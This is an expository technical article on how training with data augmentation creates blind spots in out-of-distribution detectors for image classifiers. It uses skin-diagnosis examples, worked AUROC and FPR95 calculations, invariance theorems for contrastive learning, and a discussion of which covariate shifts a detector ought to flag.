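# Blind spots of out-of-distribution detectors trained with data augmentation

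## What an out-of-distribution detector does and where data augmentation enters

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unlike a model's training data an input is, and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. It usually screens inputs for a task model, the neural network that does the actual job, such as naming the disease in a photograph of skin. This screening is needed because a task model gives an answer for any input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and on average the network assigned 91% probability to its predicted digit.

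Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution. When only normal data are available for training, as in much factory inspection, researchers usually call an out-of-distribution detector an "anomaly detector".

Data augmentation creates extra training examples by altering existing ones, for instance by cropping, rotating, recolouring or adding noise. Most image models are trained this way, which teaches them to treat altered copies of one input as the same. A detector that relies on such a model may therefore fail to flag inputs altered in the same ways. A blind spot is a shift that a detector flags no more often than it flags normal inputs.

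### From a photograph to a flag

One example is a skin classifier from Google, described in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Roy, Ren and colleagues, 2021). The data were 14,427 cases from clinics in California and Hawaii, each with up to six photographs from ordinary digital cameras. The classifier had to identify the 26 most common conditions, which made up about four fifths of the cases. Another 199 conditions were too rare to learn individually, so Roy and colleagues treated them as the unknowns that a detector should catch.

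The network's encoder turns each 448-by-448-pixel photograph of a case into a list of numbers, and the network averages these lists over the case. A further layer condenses the average into 512 numbers, the features. The last layer converts the features into probabilities, one per condition, and the task model reports the most likely one. The detector uses the features or the probabilities to compute a single number, the score s(x) of the input x. If s(x) is above the threshold λ, the detector flags the case for a clinician to review. Otherwise it accepts the diagnosis. Many papers use the opposite sign. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), for example, a high score means a normal input, and the detector accepts when the score is at least λ. Because the convention varies, it is worth checking before reusing code.

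The threshold is set using only normal data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual choice, a value at which the detector accepts a high fraction of normal inputs, such as 95%. Engineers therefore know the false alarm rate in advance, as long as normal inputs don't change, but the miss rate depends on which out-of-distribution inputs the detector later receives.

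### What the score measures

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence, which Hendrycks and Gimpel measured as the largest class probability. They treated a low value as a sign that the input may be out of distribution. This works better than the noise example suggests. The classifier gave most real digits even more than the 91% confidence it gave noise, so ranking inputs by confidence still separated the two fairly well.

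Other scores measure distance among the features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean μ_c of the training features for each class c, and one covariance matrix Σ that records how widely the features spread in each direction. With f(x) for the features of x, the score is

s(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c),

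which is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. A step in a direction where the training features hardly vary counts for more than an equal step elsewhere. Sun and colleagues do without class means. They scale every feature vector to length one, store the training vectors, and score an input by its distance to the k-th nearest of them (k = 50 when training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes).

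Another kind of score is the reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an input and rebuild it. An autoencoder trained only on normal data tends to rebuild unfamiliar inputs badly. In *CutPaste*, Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021) argue that summing errors pixel by pixel captures little of what an image shows. They instead train a classifier on synthetic anomalies, which are normal examples altered to stand in for abnormal ones.

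None of these numbers directly measures whether an input comes from a different source. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of confidence and distance scores in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Confidence measures how sure the classifier is among the classes it knows, and distance measures how unusual the features are, so an unfamiliar input can be classified confidently and have ordinary features. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. The training hadn't required the network to tell dogs from cats, their features overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance did barely better than chance at detecting the dogs. That blind spot comes from the choice of classes, and augmentation can add others.

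### Semantic and covariate shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the training data and the data met in use. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the two main kinds with pets. If the training photographs show dogs on grass, a dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a covariate shift, because the input looks different but the correct label is still "dog". The distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while the distribution of labels given an input, P(Y|X), stays the same. A fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is a semantic shift, because the fox belongs to a class absent from training and none of the available labels is correct.

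For skin photographs, a different camera would be a covariate shift and an unfamiliar disease would be a semantic shift. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) measured how differently the two kinds of shift can affect a task model. The study trained a network on cancer-centred image collections, froze it, and fitted a new final layer for each test collection. Balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the classes, was 0.62 on familiar material. It was 0.21 on a collection made up mostly of other conditions, such as inflammations and infections, where guessing among the seven categories would give about 0.14. For the same network, the gap between skin tones was 0.14 with the diseases held broadly fixed, though this test had only 55 to 77 images per tone group. Real shifts also mix the two kinds, and the collection with the unfamiliar diseases varied in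 skin tone too.

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag only new kinds of object or also differences in camera or image compression. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, want only new kinds of object flagged, and *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes a way to combine several detectors, takes the same position. The method in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) is meant to detect both.

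### AUROC and FPR95 on ten photographs

Nearly every evaluation reports the same two metrics. In an example with ten skin photographs, a higher score means a more unusual input. The five photographs of known conditions score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the five of unknown conditions score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores as more unusual than a random normal one. In this example, the unknown photograph at 4 outscores three of the normal ones, those at 6 and 7 outscore four each, and those at 9 and 10 outscore all five. The unknown photograph therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. Guessing would give 50%, and perfect separation would give 100%.

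FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs. With five normal photographs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold goes just above 8. The unknown photographs at 4, 6 and 7 fall below it, and FPR95 is 60%. If the normal photograph at 8 had scored 5.5 instead, FPR95 would be 20% and AUROC 92%. So a few odd-looking normal images can make a detector perform badly at its working threshold while its AUROC stays respectable.

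Some papers define FPR95 the other way round. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) defines it as the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the shifted ones. For the ten photographs, that threshold flags everything from 4 upwards, including the normal photographs at 5 and 8, so FPR95 is 40%. Roy and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 72.1% and an FPR95 of 81.3% from classifier confidence on their rare skin conditions, and 68.1% and 90.4% from Mahalanobis distance. Under either definition, a detector with either of these FPR95 values gets at least four fifths of one group wrong at that threshold.

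AUROC can also fall below 50%. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) studied networks trained to hide which of two skin-image collections a picture came from. The networks were trained adversarially, against a component that predicted the source, rather than with augmentation. Mahalanobis distance then detected the second collection with an AUROC of about 40%, because its images lay closer to the class means than normal test images did. A separate classifier, fitted to the same features using source labels, still recovered the source with an AUROC of 72% to 81%, so the features retained information about the source that the Mahalanobis score could not use.

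Neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects how rare OOD inputs are, and Ahmed and Courville warn that AUROC looks too good when they are very rare. If ten photographs in a thousand show unknown conditions and FPR95 is 60%, the detector catches four of the ten and also flags about fifty in-distribution photographs. Only about one in thirteen flagged photographs then shows an unknown condition.

### How augmentation reaches the detector

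Engineers augment training data because labelled data are scarce and because users' photographs will vary in ways that should not change the answer, such as a mole appearing upside down. They want the network to be invariant to these changes, meaning that it gives the same output, or the same internal features, before and after the change. Augmentation enters a detector in three ways, and a single system can use more than one.

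Data augmentation most commonly enters through the task model, which trains on altered copies of images that keep the original label. Roy and colleagues flipped their photographs, varied brightness, contrast, saturation and hue, blurred them, and rotated them by up to 150 degrees either way. Training penalises the network whenever it gives a rotated picture of eczema another diagnosis, so the network learns to disregard rotation. Any score computed from the network is also unaffected by rotation, because it is calculated from features that do not change.

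It is hard to tell from a network's accuracy whether its training recipe has weakened OOD detection. Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 networks of one design, all trained on the photograph collection ImageNet with different recipes, and averaged 21 detection scores over eight OOD test sets. Detection improved with accuracy up to the level of the standard recipe, then declined slightly as newer recipes raised accuracy further (a rank correlation of −0.08). The decline varied a good deal between scores.

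Contrastive learning builds invariance in more directly. It trains an encoder, often without any labels, to give altered copies of one input similar features and different inputs dissimilar ones. In SimCLR, the method of Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, each image in a batch of N yields two copies, cropped, recoloured and blurred at random. A small extra network, the projection head, turns the encoder's features into a vector z for each copy. For a matched pair i and j the loss is

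ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(sim(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(sim(z_i, z_k)/τ) ],

where sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, τ is a constant that sets how sharply differences count, and the sum runs over the other 2N − 1 copies in the batch. The loss falls as the matched copies move together and everything else moves away. An augmentation used like this is an aligned augmentation.

Chen and colleagues tested what information the training erases. They added rotation by multiples of 90 degrees to the alterations, then trained small networks to guess which of the four rotations an image had undergone. The networks were right 67.6% of the time when given the encoder's features and 25.6% of the time when given the projection head's output, where chance is 25%. The loss was uneven, since networks given the projection head's output still distinguished colour images from greyscale ones 97.4% of the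 time, against 80% for guessing.

Detector builders favour contrastive encoders because they often improve detection. Sun and colleagues used CIFAR-10 images as normal data and cut the average FPR95 of their nearest-neighbour score from 29.15% to 11.07% by switching to a contrastive loss that also pulls together images of the same class. The contrastive network trained for five times as many passes through the data, so the loss may not account for all of the improvement. Contrastive encoders also rely on strong augmentation. Chen and colleagues found that heavier colour distortion helped contrastive training but had no effect on ordinary supervised training or harmed it.

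Augmentation can also serve the opposite purpose, creating synthetic anomalies for a detector to learn from. CutPaste cuts a small rectangle out of a normal image, sometimes rotates it or changes its colours, and pastes it back at a random place. A network learns to tell pasted images from untouched ones, and a distance score on its features is then used to detect real defects. On MVTec, a benchmark of manufactured objects and materials, the best version trained from scratch reached an average AUROC of 95.2%, though the pasted patches hardly resembled the real scratches and cracks. Training also applies ordinary shifts and colour changes to both the untouched and the pasted images, so the network learns to react to a misplaced patch but ignore a change of colour over the whole image.

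The same alteration can serve either purpose. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) kept the contrastive set-up but pushed rotated copies away from the original, as if they were different images, which makes rotation a shifting augmentation. Its detector reached an average AUROC of 94.3% when trained on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, compared with 90.1% for the best earlier method. The skin classifier, by contrast, learns to ignore rotation. In both systems, a person chose how to treat rotation before any unusual input arrived.

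Choosing a good augmentation would be easy if the builder knew which anomalies to expect. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) argues that synthetic anomalies work when the augmentation mimics whatever produces the real ones, and it proposes tuning the augmentation on unlabelled data that already contain some real anomalies. A team guarding a new system may have no such data. Which shifts can a detector trained with augmentation flag, and can anyone know this before it goes into use?

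## How a learned invariance becomes a blind spot

Training with augmentation can make an encoder completely invariant to an alteration, so that an input has the same features before and after it is altered. A detector that uses only those features cannot distinguish the two versions. In practice, encoders are seldom completely invariant, so most blind spots are partial. They have several causes, some easier to fix than others.

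### Alterations the encoder ignores completely

Let f be the encoder and T an alteration, such as turning a photograph upside down. Suppose training has made the features identical before and after, so that f(T(x)) = f(x) for every normal input x. A detector that reads only the features computes its score as s(x) = h(f(x)) for some function h. It follows that

s(T(x)) = h(f(T(x))) = h(f(x)) = s(x).

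The function h returns the same score for both versions of the photograph because it receives the same numbers for both. This is true of any h, including the classifier's largest probability, a Mahalanobis distance, the distance to the 50th nearest neighbour, and a second network trained on thousands of photographs labelled "upside down".

If a detector gives every photograph and its upside-down copy the same score, its AUROC for telling the two groups apart is 50%. For example, if five normal photographs score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, so do their upside-down copies. Among the 25 pairs of one upside-down and one upright photograph, the upside-down one scores higher in 10, lower in 10 and the same in 5. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 12.5 out of 25. The result holds for any number of photographs, because the two groups have the same scores. A threshold that accepts 95% of the upright photographs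 also accepts 95% of the upside-down ones, so FPR95 is 95%.

*A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (Balogh, 2026) gives a general form of this condition. An encoding is free of exact blind spots only if no alteration that matters for the task leaves it unchanged, apart from the trivial alteration that does nothing. Balogh's example from outside machine learning is the check digit in some health identifiers, such as the Hungarian patient number. Certain swaps of digits leave the check digit the same, so the check can't catch them.

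The proof doesn't apply if the detector uses information that doesn't come from the encoder. For example, a detector that also measured the raw image's average brightness could flag a dark photograph even if the encoder ignored brightness completely.

### Partial loss and widened reference data

An encoder may weaken a signal without removing it. Suppose a photograph's brightness b has mean 0 and variance 1 over normal data, and the encoder outputs u = 0.1b + n, where n is unrelated variation with variance 1. If every incoming photograph is 4 units too bright, u rises by only 0.4, well within its ordinary variation. Even a detector designed to flag high values of u would reach an AUROC of only about 61%. No later processing of u can do better, because it cannot add information about b.

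Whether a weak signal becomes a blind spot can depend on the detector's score. Without the variation n, the encoder would output u = 0.1b, and the variance of u would be 0.01. Mahalanobis distance divides by this variance, which would undo the shrinking. The squared distance of the bright photograph would be 0.4² / 0.01 = 16, the same as if the encoder had output b itself. In a plain nearest-neighbour distance, the difference would be only 0.4, which variation in other features could easily hide.

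A blind spot can also form when the features keep all the information but the detector accepts too wide a range of inputs as normal. This happens when the reference data, the examples that define normal features for the detector, include altered copies. Suppose the features are the shape of a mole and the brightness of the picture, which are independent and each have mean 0 and variance 1. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then shape² + brightness². If both features follow a bell curve, 95% of normal photographs score below 5.99, so an engineer would set the threshold there. A photograph with an average mole shape and a brightness 4 units above the mean scores 16, and the detector flags it.

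Now suppose the engineer computes the mean and variance from augmented copies, and random brightness jitter raises the variance of brightness in the reference data from 1 to 10. The score becomes shape² + brightness²/10. The same photograph scores 1.6, far below the threshold, so the detector accepts it. The encoder still outputs a brightness of 4, but that value is now within the normal range of the reference data.

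With jitter, the detector starts to flag a photograph with an average mole at 7.7 units of brightness instead of 2.4. Setting the threshold on unaltered photographs, which vary less than the jittered copies, helps a little. It lowers the threshold to about 3.95 and the flagging point to about 6.3 units. If a faulty camera makes all photographs 4 units brighter, the detector without jitter flags about 96% of them. The detector with jitter and the lower threshold flags about 16%, compared with 5% of normal photographs.

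This kind of blind spot is limited, because the detector still catches extreme brightness. If the encoder's output didn't depend on brightness at all, the detector would miss even extreme brightness. For a distance score, recomputing the mean and variance from unaltered photographs is an easy fix. That fix doesn't work for a classifier's confidence, which has no separate reference data to recompute because the altered copies have shaped the network's weights.

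Research on why augmentation helps task models describes the same widening as a benefit. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, found that augmentation broadens the range of inputs that the training data cover. On CIFAR-10 images damaged by common corruptions, strong augmentation helped classifiers more than any number of extra undamaged training images. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *ArCL*, proved that contrastive training on normal data with augmentation in effect fits the encoder to the augmented data instead of the originals. In their example, an encoder trained on grey digits with random colouring should work well on unseen red digits. A detector built on that encoder would probably not flag red digits as unusual.

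An engineer can train a probe to find out whether the features lack the information needed to detect a shift or the score fails to use it. A probe is a small classifier trained on the features, with each input labeled normal or shifted. *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the properties of materials, uses probes this way. In its "encoder bottleneck" tasks, neither the probes nor the detectors did much better than guessing. In its "method bottleneck" tasks, the probes separated normal from shifted inputs, but the detectors did not. Linear probes and small neural networks gave nearly the same results (a correlation of 0.971), so the linear probes did not miss the signal just because it was too complex for them. Only a different encoder or a second source of information can help with an encoder bottleneck.

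### What contrastive learning keeps

Contrastive learning rewards invariance directly. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) prove which information the encoder will keep under certain assumptions.

They treat an image as the product of hidden factors, such as the object's shape, its position and the colour of the light. The factors that augmentation never changes are the content c, and those that it may change are the style s. A rendering process r turns the factors into an image, x = r(c, s), and augmentation yields a second image x̃ = r(c, s̃) with the same content and different style. The encoder f minimises

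E‖f(x) − f(x̃)‖² − H(f(x)).

The first term is the average squared distance between the features of the two images. The entropy H increases as the features spread out more evenly. The SimCLR loss from the previous section approximates this objective when the batch is large, because pushing the features of different images apart spreads them out. Under the theorem, an encoder that reaches the minimum satisfies f(x) = φ(c) for some invertible function φ, so its features contain all the information about the content and no other information about the image.

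If the features depended even slightly on a style factor such as hue, some pairs of copies would receive different features, because augmentation sometimes changes the hue. The first term would then be above zero, so the encoder would not be at the minimum. The encoder could also make the first term zero by giving every image the same features, but the entropy term penalises that, and entropy is largest when the features reflect every difference in content.

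The features are therefore exactly invariant to a shift that changes only style, so every detection score based on them has an AUROC of 50%. The theorem defines style by what the augmentations change, regardless of what matters for the task, so hue counts as style if colour distortion is one of the augmentations. Von Kügelgen and colleagues advise particular care about this in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging.

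The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The rendering process is smooth and invertible, so an image fully determines its factors.
- The factors vary continuously, and every combination of them can occur.
- Augmentation has some chance of changing each style factor, including by small amounts.
- The encoder outputs exactly as many features as there are content factors.
- Training has unlimited data and reaches the best possible solution.

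In practice, an encoder with too few features keeps only a mixture of the content, while one with too many uses the extra features to store some style, because that increases the entropy.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the theorem on artificial data with five content factors and five style factors. They measured how well a regression could recover each group from the features, using R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. When all the factors were independent, R² was 1.00 for content and 0.07 for style. When style depended partly on content, R² was 0.99 for content and 0.80 for style. The higher style score would not help a detector much, because features that hold only content can predict the style that usually goes with it but do not change when an unusual style appears.

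The second test used rendered pictures of seven kinds of object, such as a teapot, a hare and a cow, each lit by a coloured spotlight. The researchers trained an encoder with eight output features under different augmentations and measured what a simple model could recover from those features. Random guessing would identify the object's class with an accuracy of 0.14.

| Augmentation in training | Object class | Object position | Object rotation | Object hue | Background hue |
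|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation by quarter turns | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

Colour distortion removed hue, as the theorem predicts, but the other results matched the theorem less closely. Rotating the whole picture also moves the object, so the encoder lost position as well as rotation. Small crops removed almost everything, including the object's class, which cropping was supposed to preserve, because the encoder could match two crops of the same picture by background colour alone. Adding colour distortion made background colour useless for matching, and the encoder then kept the class in full. A list of augmentations is therefore an unreliable guide to what an encoder loses, since the encoder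 may lose factors that no augmentation was meant to affect, and adding another augmentation can restore some of them.

### What training without labels never needed

The small crops show that an encoder can drop information simply because its training task did not require it. *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2025) formalizes this as a theorem about detectors trained without class labels and calls the failure "label blindness".

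The theorem uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(a) measures the uncertainty about a, and the mutual information I(a; b) measures how much knowing b reduces it. If I(a; b) = 0, then b tells us nothing about a. Suppose each input x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The training task y₁ depends only on x₁, and the class labels y₂, which the network never sees, depend only on x₂. For photographs of faces, the task might be to match two altered copies of the same picture, x₁ might be the person's identity, and x₂ the facial expression. Training looks for features z that minimise

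I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁),

where β is a constant. The loss rewards features that help with the task and penalises all other information about the input. Yang and colleagues proved that if z keeps everything relevant to the task and minimises this loss, then I(x₂; z) = 0.

The argument is that all features good enough for the task are equally informative about it, so the loss can rank them only by how much information they store. Information about x₂ adds to that total without helping the task, so the smallest set of features leaves it out. Choosing training images by class, for example only happy and sad faces, selects on x₂. Because x₂ is independent of x₁, this doesn't change what the task requires. The features therefore carry no information about the classes, I(y₂; z) = 0, and a detector can't distinguish an angry face from the happy and sad ones it trained on.

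Strict independence is rare, so Yang and colleagues used Fano's inequality to cover the approximate case. It sets a minimum on the error rate P(e) of any attempt to name the class from the features. With seven equally common expressions, it reads

H_b(e) + P(e) log₂ 6 ≥ log₂ 7 − I(z; y₂),

where H_b(e) is the entropy of the yes-or-no event that an error occurs. With no information in the features, at least 86% of the guesses are wrong, which is the same as guessing at random. With a tenth of a bit out of a possible 2.8, at least 71% are still wrong. The bound concerns naming the expression, though, and says less about the easier question of whether an expression is new.

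To test the theory, Yang and colleagues held out a random 25% of the classes in each dataset as unknowns and trained on the rest, repeating this three times with different splits. They call the task adjacent OOD detection, because the unknown images come from the same dataset as the known ones and differ only in class. The baseline was a supervised classifier, with images scored by its largest class probability. They compared it with a SimCLR encoder trained without labels, with images scored by distance to their nearest neighbours in the training data or by Mahalanobis distance. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent.

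| Dataset | Classes | Supervised, class probability | SimCLR, nearest neighbour | SimCLR, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 7 expressions | 70.8 | 52.0 | 55.0 |
| Cars | 196 models | 69.2 | 52.5 | 52.7 |
| Food | 101 dishes | 78.8 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 objects | 78.3 | 68.8 | 70.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 objects | 85.3 | 77.6 | 77.6 |

SimCLR was close to chance on faces and cars, and did better on datasets whose classes look less alike. It was nearly perfect when the unknown images came from an unrelated dataset, with an encoder trained on faces reaching an AUROC of 99.7% against CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles. Someone who tested the face detector only on CIFAR-10 would conclude that it worked very well.

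The supervised and SimCLR networks both trained with random rotation, flips, crops, greyscale and colour jitter. The choice of augmentation therefore can't explain the gap between them, which was 19 points on faces, 17 on cars and 18 on food for the nearest-neighbour score. Labels evidently restored some of the class information that SimCLR had lost. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the supervised network trained for fewer passes through the data and used a different score. The supervised network also performed poorly on faces, accepting 88% of those with unknown expressions when the threshold was set to accept 95% of normal faces.

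The problem seems to go beyond aligned augmentation, because two other detectors in the experiment scored near 50% on faces, cars and food without training on matched pairs of altered copies. One learned to guess how far an image had been rotated. The other used a generative model to fill in masked squares of an image and measured how much the result differed from the original. An image model pretrained on captioned pictures from the web reached 81% on cars and 85% on food with its best score, but no more than 59% on faces. Captions often name a car's make or a dish, whereas the pictures captioned "angry" included things like a fist.

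The compression assumption is harder to defend than the independence assumption. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work to support the view that networks generally compress away what their task does not need. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem supports the opposite view for contrastive learning, because the entropy term favours features that store as much as possible about everything augmentation leaves unchanged. Cropping, flipping and recolouring mostly leave a facial expression unchanged, so it counts as content under the theorem and the encoder should keep it. The label blindness argument instead predicts that the encoder drops the expression, because identity is enough to match the augmented copies.

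The near-chance AUROC on faces seems to support label blindness, but it isn't conclusive because distance scores can fail even when the features contain the needed information, as in the "method bottleneck" tasks of *MOOD*. Training a probe on the SimCLR features to recognise expressions would be a more direct test. Even without that test, an engineer should not expect a detector trained without labels to flag a new class that differs from the known ones only in details the training task could ignore.

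### Where real networks fall short of invariance

The arguments so far assume that training makes the network fully invariant. Often the network becomes only partly invariant, so its features still vary with the augmentation, and a detector can use that variation.

Ordinary supervised training with augmentation rewards a network for giving altered copies of an input the same label, not for giving them identical features. *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (2020) makes the general point that augmentation lowers the average error over altered copies, which a network can achieve without becoming an invariant function. *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* (2019) reports that the internal features of a classifier trained with augmentation were no more invariant than the raw pixels. Adding a loss term that rewarded invariance made the features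 more invariant, and accuracy stayed about the same (92.2% against 91.5%).

*A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation* (2018) compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without a given augmentation. The augmented network was more invariant in all but the first one or two layers, with the largest gains in the first third of the network and at the final pooling step. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because augmentation can make a network more invariant than it would otherwise be and still leave it no more invariant than the pixels. Both findings suggest that a detector that uses the early layers of an ordinary classifier may catch alterations that one using the final features misses.

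Contrastive encoders follow the same pattern. Chen and colleagues could recover rotation from an encoder's features but not from the projection head's output. In their tests on pictures of objects, von Kügelgen and colleagues also measured a layer just before the final one. After training with large crops, the object's position scored between 0.32 and 0.41 at this layer, compared with 0.09 at the output. After training with colour distortion, background hue scored 0.01 at both layers. Using an earlier layer can recover some of what the output has lost, but it can't be relied on to recover the factor that augmentation varied.

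Invariance also tends to hold only for the kinds of change and the kinds of image that occurred in training. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) found that training CIFAR-10 networks on shifted images made them less sensitive to shifts mainly when the test images were shifted by the same procedure, for example with the same treatment of the borders. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) found that rotation invariance learned through augmentation carried over "mildly" to images from other datasets.

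Learned invariance is strongest on photographs of familiar subjects. Its limited reach therefore helps a detector less when only the camera or lighting changes than when the subject is also unfamiliar.

Rare alterations can stay visible for another reason. A contrastive loss averages over the alterations drawn in training, so an encoder can do well overall while handling a seldom-drawn one badly. Zhao and colleagues prove this with a two-number example in which the label depends on the first number and augmentation multiplies the second by a random value that is usually small. The loss can be arbitrarily close to zero while classification performance still differs substantially between two particular multipliers. A colour change applied to one training image in a thousand may therefore be easier to detect than one applied to half of them. Their method, ArCL, removes this unevenness by aligning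 the two augmented copies of an image that lie farthest apart. This makes the task model more robust, but it would probably also make the blind spot more complete.

Invariance may also come from variation already present in the training images. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) concluded that this was the main source of invariance in the networks it studied, except for invariance to shifts in position, which standard augmentation did strengthen. If the training photographs come from twenty cameras, the network may ignore differences between cameras even without an augmentation for them.

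### Reading likely blind spots off an augmentation list

An engineer can use these findings to predict blind spots before running any test. This starts with a full list of the alterations used in training, with the range and frequency of each. Named recipes need to be broken down into individual alterations. TrivialAug, for example, stands for a random choice from 14 colour and geometric changes, used together with flips and crops. The engineer also needs to consider combinations. A left-right flip followed by a top-bottom flip is a half turn, so a list with both flips covers upside-down photographs even if its rotations stop at 150 degrees.

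The next step is to write down which property of the image each alteration varies, and what could vary the same property in use. For the skin classifier of Roy and colleagues, the list might look like this:

| Augmentation | Property varied | Shifts the detector may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Flips and rotation | Orientation | Photographs taken from an odd angle |
| Brightness and contrast | Exposure | Dim rooms, flash, a faulty sensor |
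| Saturation and hue | Colour | A new camera, coloured lighting, a real change in skin colour |
| Blur | Sharpness | Poor focus, a dirty lens |

The risk in each row depends on how the network was built and used. A blind spot is more likely if training used a contrastive loss on the alteration rather than an ordinary classification loss, applied the alteration often, and covered the range expected in use. It is also more likely if the detector uses only the final features and not the early layers, or if it takes its reference data from augmented images.

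Some blind spots will not be on the list of augmentations. To find them, it helps to check whether an augmentation changes other properties as a side effect, as rotating a whole picture also moves the object in it. It also helps to check whether the network could have done its training task without using a given property. If it could, as with facial expressions in the SimCLR experiment, the detector may be blind to changes in that property even though no augmentation varied it. Variation already present in the training images is worth checking too, since a network can also learn to ignore that.

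A predicted blind spot is not always a problem. The task model built on the same features also makes the same prediction before and after the alteration, and that prediction is probably still right for a photograph taken at an odd angle. The row for saturation and hue is more worrying because it covers redness or yellowing of the skin, which can change the correct diagnosis, as well as harmless differences between cameras.

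## Deciding which shifts the detector must flag

A blind spot is a problem only if the difference the detector ignores matters, so an engineer has to decide which shifts to flag before choosing augmentations or a detection score.

The detector clearly should flag inputs from new classes, because the task model has no correct answer for them. Researchers disagree about whether it should also flag covariate shift, and that choice determines whether an invariance learned from augmentation is a success or a defect.

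### The case for ignoring covariate shift

Engineers augment training data so that the task model copes with new cameras, noise and lighting. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li and colleagues) points out that using the same network's predictions to signal such changes works against that aim. A hospital that buys a new scanner wants the model to diagnose correctly from its images, and a warning on every scan would be little help.

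The argument is stronger for anomaly detectors, which learn from normal data alone and can come to rely on anything those data have in common. Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a bank where most transactions happen in business hours. A detector may learn to treat daytime transactions as normal, and so miss fraud at noon and flag honest customers who pay bills at night.

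A simplified version of the problem represents each input as three numbers. In a normal input, the first two are equal and lie between 0 and 1. The third represents the environment, such as the hospital that made the image, and is 0 throughout the training data. An encoder that keeps all three numbers makes normal inputs from a new hospital look unusual. An encoder that keeps only the first gives the normal input (1, 1, 1) and the anomaly (1, 2, 1) the same feature. The right encoder keeps the first two and drops the third.

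Carvalho and colleagues tested this on microscope images of tissue from five hospitals, which differ in stains, imaging procedures and patients. The detectors learned normal tissue from two or three hospitals and had to find tumours in images from the others. Penalizing differences between hospitals in the features of normal tissue during training raised AUROC on the unseen hospitals by 2% to 8% across the detectors tested. In another test, water birds were normal and land birds were anomalies. Of the training pictures, 3,498 had land backgrounds and only 184 had water backgrounds. On pictures with water backgrounds, the penalty improved AUROC by 5% to 15%.

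The penalty compares only normal examples. Carvalho and colleagues conjecture that this is enough when abnormality does not itself change the features that vary with the environment. Colour in skin photographs does not meet this condition, because both a new camera and an inflammation can make a picture redder.

### The case for flagging some of it

Covariate shift, by definition, leaves the correct label unchanged, but the shifted image may no longer contain enough information to determine that label. A photograph of a melanoma taken in near darkness is still correctly labeled melanoma, but no doctor could diagnose it from that image, and neither could the task model, however well it was trained.

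Other shifts leave the picture readable but still make the model wrong. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a standard classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. The classifier still names one of its ten classes for every image, so the user can't tell from the answer alone that it may be wrong. Ink marks and colour charts in skin photographs can have a similar effect, and Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that medical metadata does not reveal them.

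A covariate shift can also be the first sign of a broken instrument. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) want a detector to catch such shifts regardless of how they affect the task model's output. A scanner with a slowly failing sensor needs repair even if the classifier is still accurate.

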